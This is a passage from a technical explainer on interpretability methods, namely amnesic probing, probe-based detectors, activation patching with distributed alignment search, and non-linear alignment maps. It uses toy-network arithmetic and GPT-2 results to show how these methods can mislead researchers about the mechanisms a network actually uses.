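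Suppose a network decides by the sign of a coordinate m and ignores another coordinate p, which holds the property. Because the two tend to go together, a probe for the property learns the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). For an input with (m, p) = (1, 3), the component along the probe's direction is 0.6·1 + 0.8·3 = 3, and removing it leaves

(1, 3) − 3·(0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 0.6).

The sign of m has flipped, so the network changes its answer, and amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that it had been using p.

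Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in language models. They trained a classifier to recognise contradictions, using data in which words such as "nobody" and "never" could not help, and then removed information about the presence of those words from its activations. A sound method would not have changed the classifier's accuracy, but when contradictions and negation words were correlated in the data used for removal, continued removal reduced the classifier to guessing.

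The controls in *Amnesic Probing* offer only partial protection. Removing random directions shows how much damage to expect from losing that many dimensions, but it is unlikely to remove the correlated features in particular. Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT the correct part-of-speech labels back and retrained its final step, which fully restored its accuracy. They acknowledge that the removal may still have taken out unrelated properties, with the labels helping BERT compensate for the loss. Kumar and colleagues' warning applies here because part of speech is closely tied to which word fits a sentence. The large drop in accuracy suggests that BERT uses part of speech, but it doesn't reliably measure how much.

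Probing and removal still disagree in current models, but not always. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether models trained on both images and text use visual information to solve problems stated only in words. For each model, they computed the difference between its average activations for text and for images, and removed the direction of that difference from the activations. In Chameleon-7B, this lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 points but did not lower it on a logic task. The two methods agreed in this case, since a probe on the same direction was most accurate at the layer where removal did the most harm.

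Probing and removing directions gave conflicting results in BAGEL, a model with separate pathways for understanding images and for generating them. A probe that used only the understanding pathway's direction reached 73% accuracy, well above what random directions gave. Removing that direction did not harm spatial tasks more than logical ones, but removing the generation pathway's direction did, by 16.8 points. BAGEL still uses something in the understanding pathway, since removing 16 directions from it lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and 32.3 points on logical ones. However, Zhang and colleagues could not separate the spatial information from whatever else those directions carry.

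### Probes as detectors

For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the network uses the information. Ravichander and colleagues criticize probes only as explanations of how a network does its task. They note that a probe can still show what information is available to someone who wants to use the activations for something else, however it got there. For example, a detector for x can read it from h₁ in the three-unit network, even though changing h₁ would be useless for controlling the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a practical case from 2025, in which the interpretability company Goodfire worked with Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, on probes that detect personal information from SAE latents.

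A probe that fails the random-network test can still work as a detector. But if a probe on a random BERT recognises negative reviews just as well as one on the trained BERT, there may be little reason to use the trained network's activations when the words alone would do.

Correlated features remain a problem, because a detector may fail on new inputs where the usual correlation breaks down. Kumar and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy on exactly those inputs, such as contradictions without negation words and harmless sentences that contain "never". They compare it with the accuracy of a classifier trained on data in which the correlated feature does not vary, and define a spuriousness score as

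|1 − (accuracy of the classifier being tested) / (accuracy of the clean classifier)|.

A detector that gets 60% of these cases right when a clean one gets 80% has a score of 0.25, even if both look excellent on ordinary data.

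## If changing an internal value changes the answer, is that how the network works?

Amnesic probing removes information from a network's activations, while activation patching replaces it with the corresponding information from another input. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on the first sentence and records one component's activations, then runs it on the second sentence, replacing that component's activations with the recorded ones. If the model answers "Paris", that component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

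Copying a whole component doesn't show which part of it carries the information, so researchers often copy only the part along one direction v, a vector of length 1. The projection of an activation on v is a single number that measures how far the activation extends in that direction. If p_A is the projection for the source input A, and p_B is the projection for the input B that the researcher is altering, the patched activation is

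(activation for B) + (p_A − p_B)v.

This gives B the value that A has along v and leaves everything at right angles to v alone.

Researchers often find v with distributed alignment search (DAS). They start with a hypothesis about how the network does its task and use it to predict the output after each patch. They then keep the network's weights fixed and train v so that the patched outputs match the predictions as closely as possible.

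### Two directions that do nothing alone

The three-unit network, with hidden values (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃, shows how a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose we run the network on an input of 1 and patch in hidden values from an input of 5. Patching unit 3 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output rises from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching unit 1 doesn't change the output because that unit is disconnected from it. Patching unit 2 doesn't change the output either, because the unit is dormant and the patch replaces 0 with 0.

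An equal mix of units 1 and 2, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, works as well as unit 3:

- projections: p_A = 5/√2 and p_B = 1/√2
- change to the activation: (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0)
- patched hidden values: (3, 2, 1)
- output: 2·2 + 1 = 5

The projections differ because unit 1 differs between the two inputs. The patch spreads that difference over units 1 and 2 and sets unit 2 to 2, a value it never takes on any ordinary input. Unit 3 still holds its old value of 1. A researcher who saw only the output might conclude that the network stores x in the sum of units 1 and 2.

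### The test on GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier found that some components in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later components use this signal to pick the other name. If a researcher patches in the signal from a version of the sentence that begins "Then, John and Mary", the model should wrongly answer "John".

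A logit is the score that a model gives to a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference here is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It averaged about 3.5, so the right name was typically about 33 times as likely. The measure of success is

1 − (logit difference after patching) / (logit difference before).

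A fall of 100% makes the two names equally likely, and a larger fall makes the wrong name more likely. A fall of 46.7% from 3.5 would leave the right name about six times as likely as the wrong one.

They patched two places, the MLP in layer 8 and the residual stream. The MLP expands its input into 3,072 hidden activations and then multiplies them by a matrix to get 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations can't affect the output. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP hardly contributed to the task. The residual stream is the running total that every component adds its output to and that later components read from.

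| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

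Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but patching a single direction inside it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that does not affect the MLP's output. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after a similar removal, and they accept it as a faithful description of how the model works. That removal was less strict, because every direction in the residual stream is connected to something later in the model. They removed only the part not read by three of the components that pick the name.

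Makelov and colleagues also repeated the search with random weights in place of the MLP's learned ones. When a patch changed the random MLP's output, they added that change to the real MLP's output. The direction that DAS found this way lowered the logit difference even more than the original direction did, so the original direction fails this randomisation test. Its effect seems to depend on the MLP's position between the components that write the signal and those that read it, not on anything the MLP has learned. The researchers therefore expect similar directions in many MLPs that lie between two communicating components.

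### Is "illusion" the right word?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, think not. Several of them developed DAS. They first applied the removal test to unit 3 of the small network, the obvious correct answer. The output ignores the direction (0, −1, 2) as well as unit 1, because 2·(−1) + 1·2 = 0. Unit 3 therefore splits into a part that the output ignores and a part that it reads:

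(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2).

Patching along the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct direction.

The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the second part at its length of about 0.45. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the part to that length gives an output of 5. In a footnote to their reply, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Makelov and colleagues did rescale, but predict that this would make the failure worse. It actually removes the failure. The misleading direction gives 2.6 without rescaling and also gives 5 with it, so the test either scores it above the correct direction or passes both. Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate the two directions here, but not because of the 1.8. The rescaling also means that the fall from 46.7% to 13.5% in GPT-2 was not just the result of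 using a shorter vector.

Makelov and colleagues had themselves conceded that the labels in the small network are artificial. We can describe the same three hidden values using a rotated set of axes:

- (1, 1, 0)/√2, the misleading direction, which now carries x to the output
- (−1, 1, −2)/√6, which varies with x but which the output ignores
- (−1, 1, 1)/√3, which is always 0 but would affect the output

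The network hasn't changed, but the misleading direction now looks like the faithful one, and unit 3 is a mix of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues reply that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. They consider such a description less natural because researchers have found that different components do different jobs.

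The second objection is that the effect is small. The learned MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions, in a model that gets about 91.6% of them right. Wu and colleagues ran the search themselves and flipped about 4% with the MLP and 70% with the residual stream. They take the low figure to mean that DAS found nothing of interest in the MLP. They also note that the logit difference can halve without changing behaviour, for example if the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that consistently shifts the log-odds by half matters even if it can't flip the answer alone. Both points seem fair. This direction might have misled a researcher who measured logit differences, but not one who counted flipped predictions.

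Makelov and colleagues got larger effects with facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, where a learned direction often changed the answer. But they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may only insert the desired answer.

Finally, Wu and colleagues argue that networks often spread information over many units, so useful directions will usually overlap with ones that later layers ignore. They regard the effects as "simply facts about how networks work". The effects do show what a patch can make the network do, but not that the network does the same thing on ordinary inputs. For GPT-2, the results from the whole-MLP patch and the random weights both suggest that it doesn't.

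### How often interventions use the wrong pathway

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions produce activations unlike those of ordinary inputs. The difference is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it is a problem if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs don't use, as in the small network.

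*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) added such pathways to four language models to measure how often DAS uses them. The added pathways were inactive on every test sentence, so switching them off showed exactly which patches depended on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", the pathways supplied more than half of the margin in 81 to 100% of DAS's successes, except for one type of pathway designed to be hard to detect.

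In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on later units going outside their usual range. But in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30% of its successes on subject-verb agreement at the last word relied on such units. Their check is unreliable when each unit stays within its usual range and only the combination is unusual, so the low figures don't rule out hidden pathways of that kind.

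### Comparing the part with the whole

Patching the whole MLP was informative because nobody had trained anything to make that patch succeed. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose the same comparison for every learned direction, using whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation at the chosen place, as the reference. On the CausalGym benchmark, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching, even though the direction DAS patches is only part of the activation that whole-state patching copies. They asked whether the excess came from the network or from training the direction.

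Let Δ be the difference between the two inputs' activations, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to those activations. To first order, meaning that we treat the rest of the network as linear over the change, patching along a direction d changes the output by

(w·d)(d·Δ).

If we split the whole space into directions at right angles to each other, the effects of patching along each one add up to w·Δ, the effect of patching everything. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching everything only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

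The three-unit network is linear, so the rule is exact there. For the patch from 5 into 1, Δ = (4, 0, 4) and w = (0, 2, 1), which gives:

- (1, 1, 0)/√2, the misleading direction: +4
- (1, −1, 0)/√2: −4
- unit 3: +4
- whole state: 4

On ordinary inputs the first two effects always cancel, but when only one of them is patched, they no longer cancel. Splitting the space into the three original units gives effects of 0, 0 and 4, which have the same total, so we can't tell from the sum which split describes the network. The misleading direction's effect is also no larger than the total effect, so we would not detect it with this check alone.

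The check would flag the direction with the largest possible effect. In this network, that direction lies halfway between w and Δ, and patching along it raises the output by about 8.3, more than twice the effect of patching the whole state. Training that kept rewarding a larger effect would select this direction over unit 3.

DAS usually trains with an objective of this kind, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired answer. A stronger push therefore keeps lowering the cross-entropy until the model is certain of that answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the influence of this objective in fourteen language models, on the last activation before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. With cross-entropy, the median effect in each model was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole state. When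 they started from the same directions but trained them to match the whole-state effect, the results were typically within about 3% of that effect.

DAS also had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places inside six smaller models. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film from a review containing the word "cherished". Copying the whole activation for that word at layer 10 had 9% of the effect of replacing the entire review, but copying only the activation's component along one learned direction had 86%. Preventing the patch from changing how much later layers attended to each word removed most of this excess.

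Training DAS to match the whole-state effect at each place again removed most of the excess. A direction trained to have an effect of a certain size will tend to have it, so the match doesn't show that the direction is faithful. In the small network, both unit 3 and the misleading direction would satisfy that objective perfectly. The experiment does show that the size of a learned effect depends heavily on the training objective, so a larger effect is not by itself better evidence.

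In the GPT-2 results, the learned MLP direction has a larger effect than the whole MLP (46.7% against −8%). The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept also has a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz point this out and say that their check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is the right one. The accepted direction may still be largely faithful, since the whole residual stream produces most of the same effect. The whole MLP's effect is negative, so it doesn't support the learned MLP direction.

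### Alignment maps without limits

DAS searches only for straight directions, and results become even harder to interpret without that restriction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied alignment maps, which are reversible functions that re-express a network's activations before the researcher swaps part of them. They proved that if any such function is allowed, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. This is an extreme case of non-identifiability, because even incompatible algorithms would all fit. The proof mainly assumes that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still produce every possible output. In experiments, flexible maps also matched an algorithm for the name task with 100% accuracy to language models that had random weights and could not do the task.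 The maps failed on names they had not seen in training, so testing on new names would have exposed the problem. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the trained model, but they too sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to believe the network stores the information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do that.
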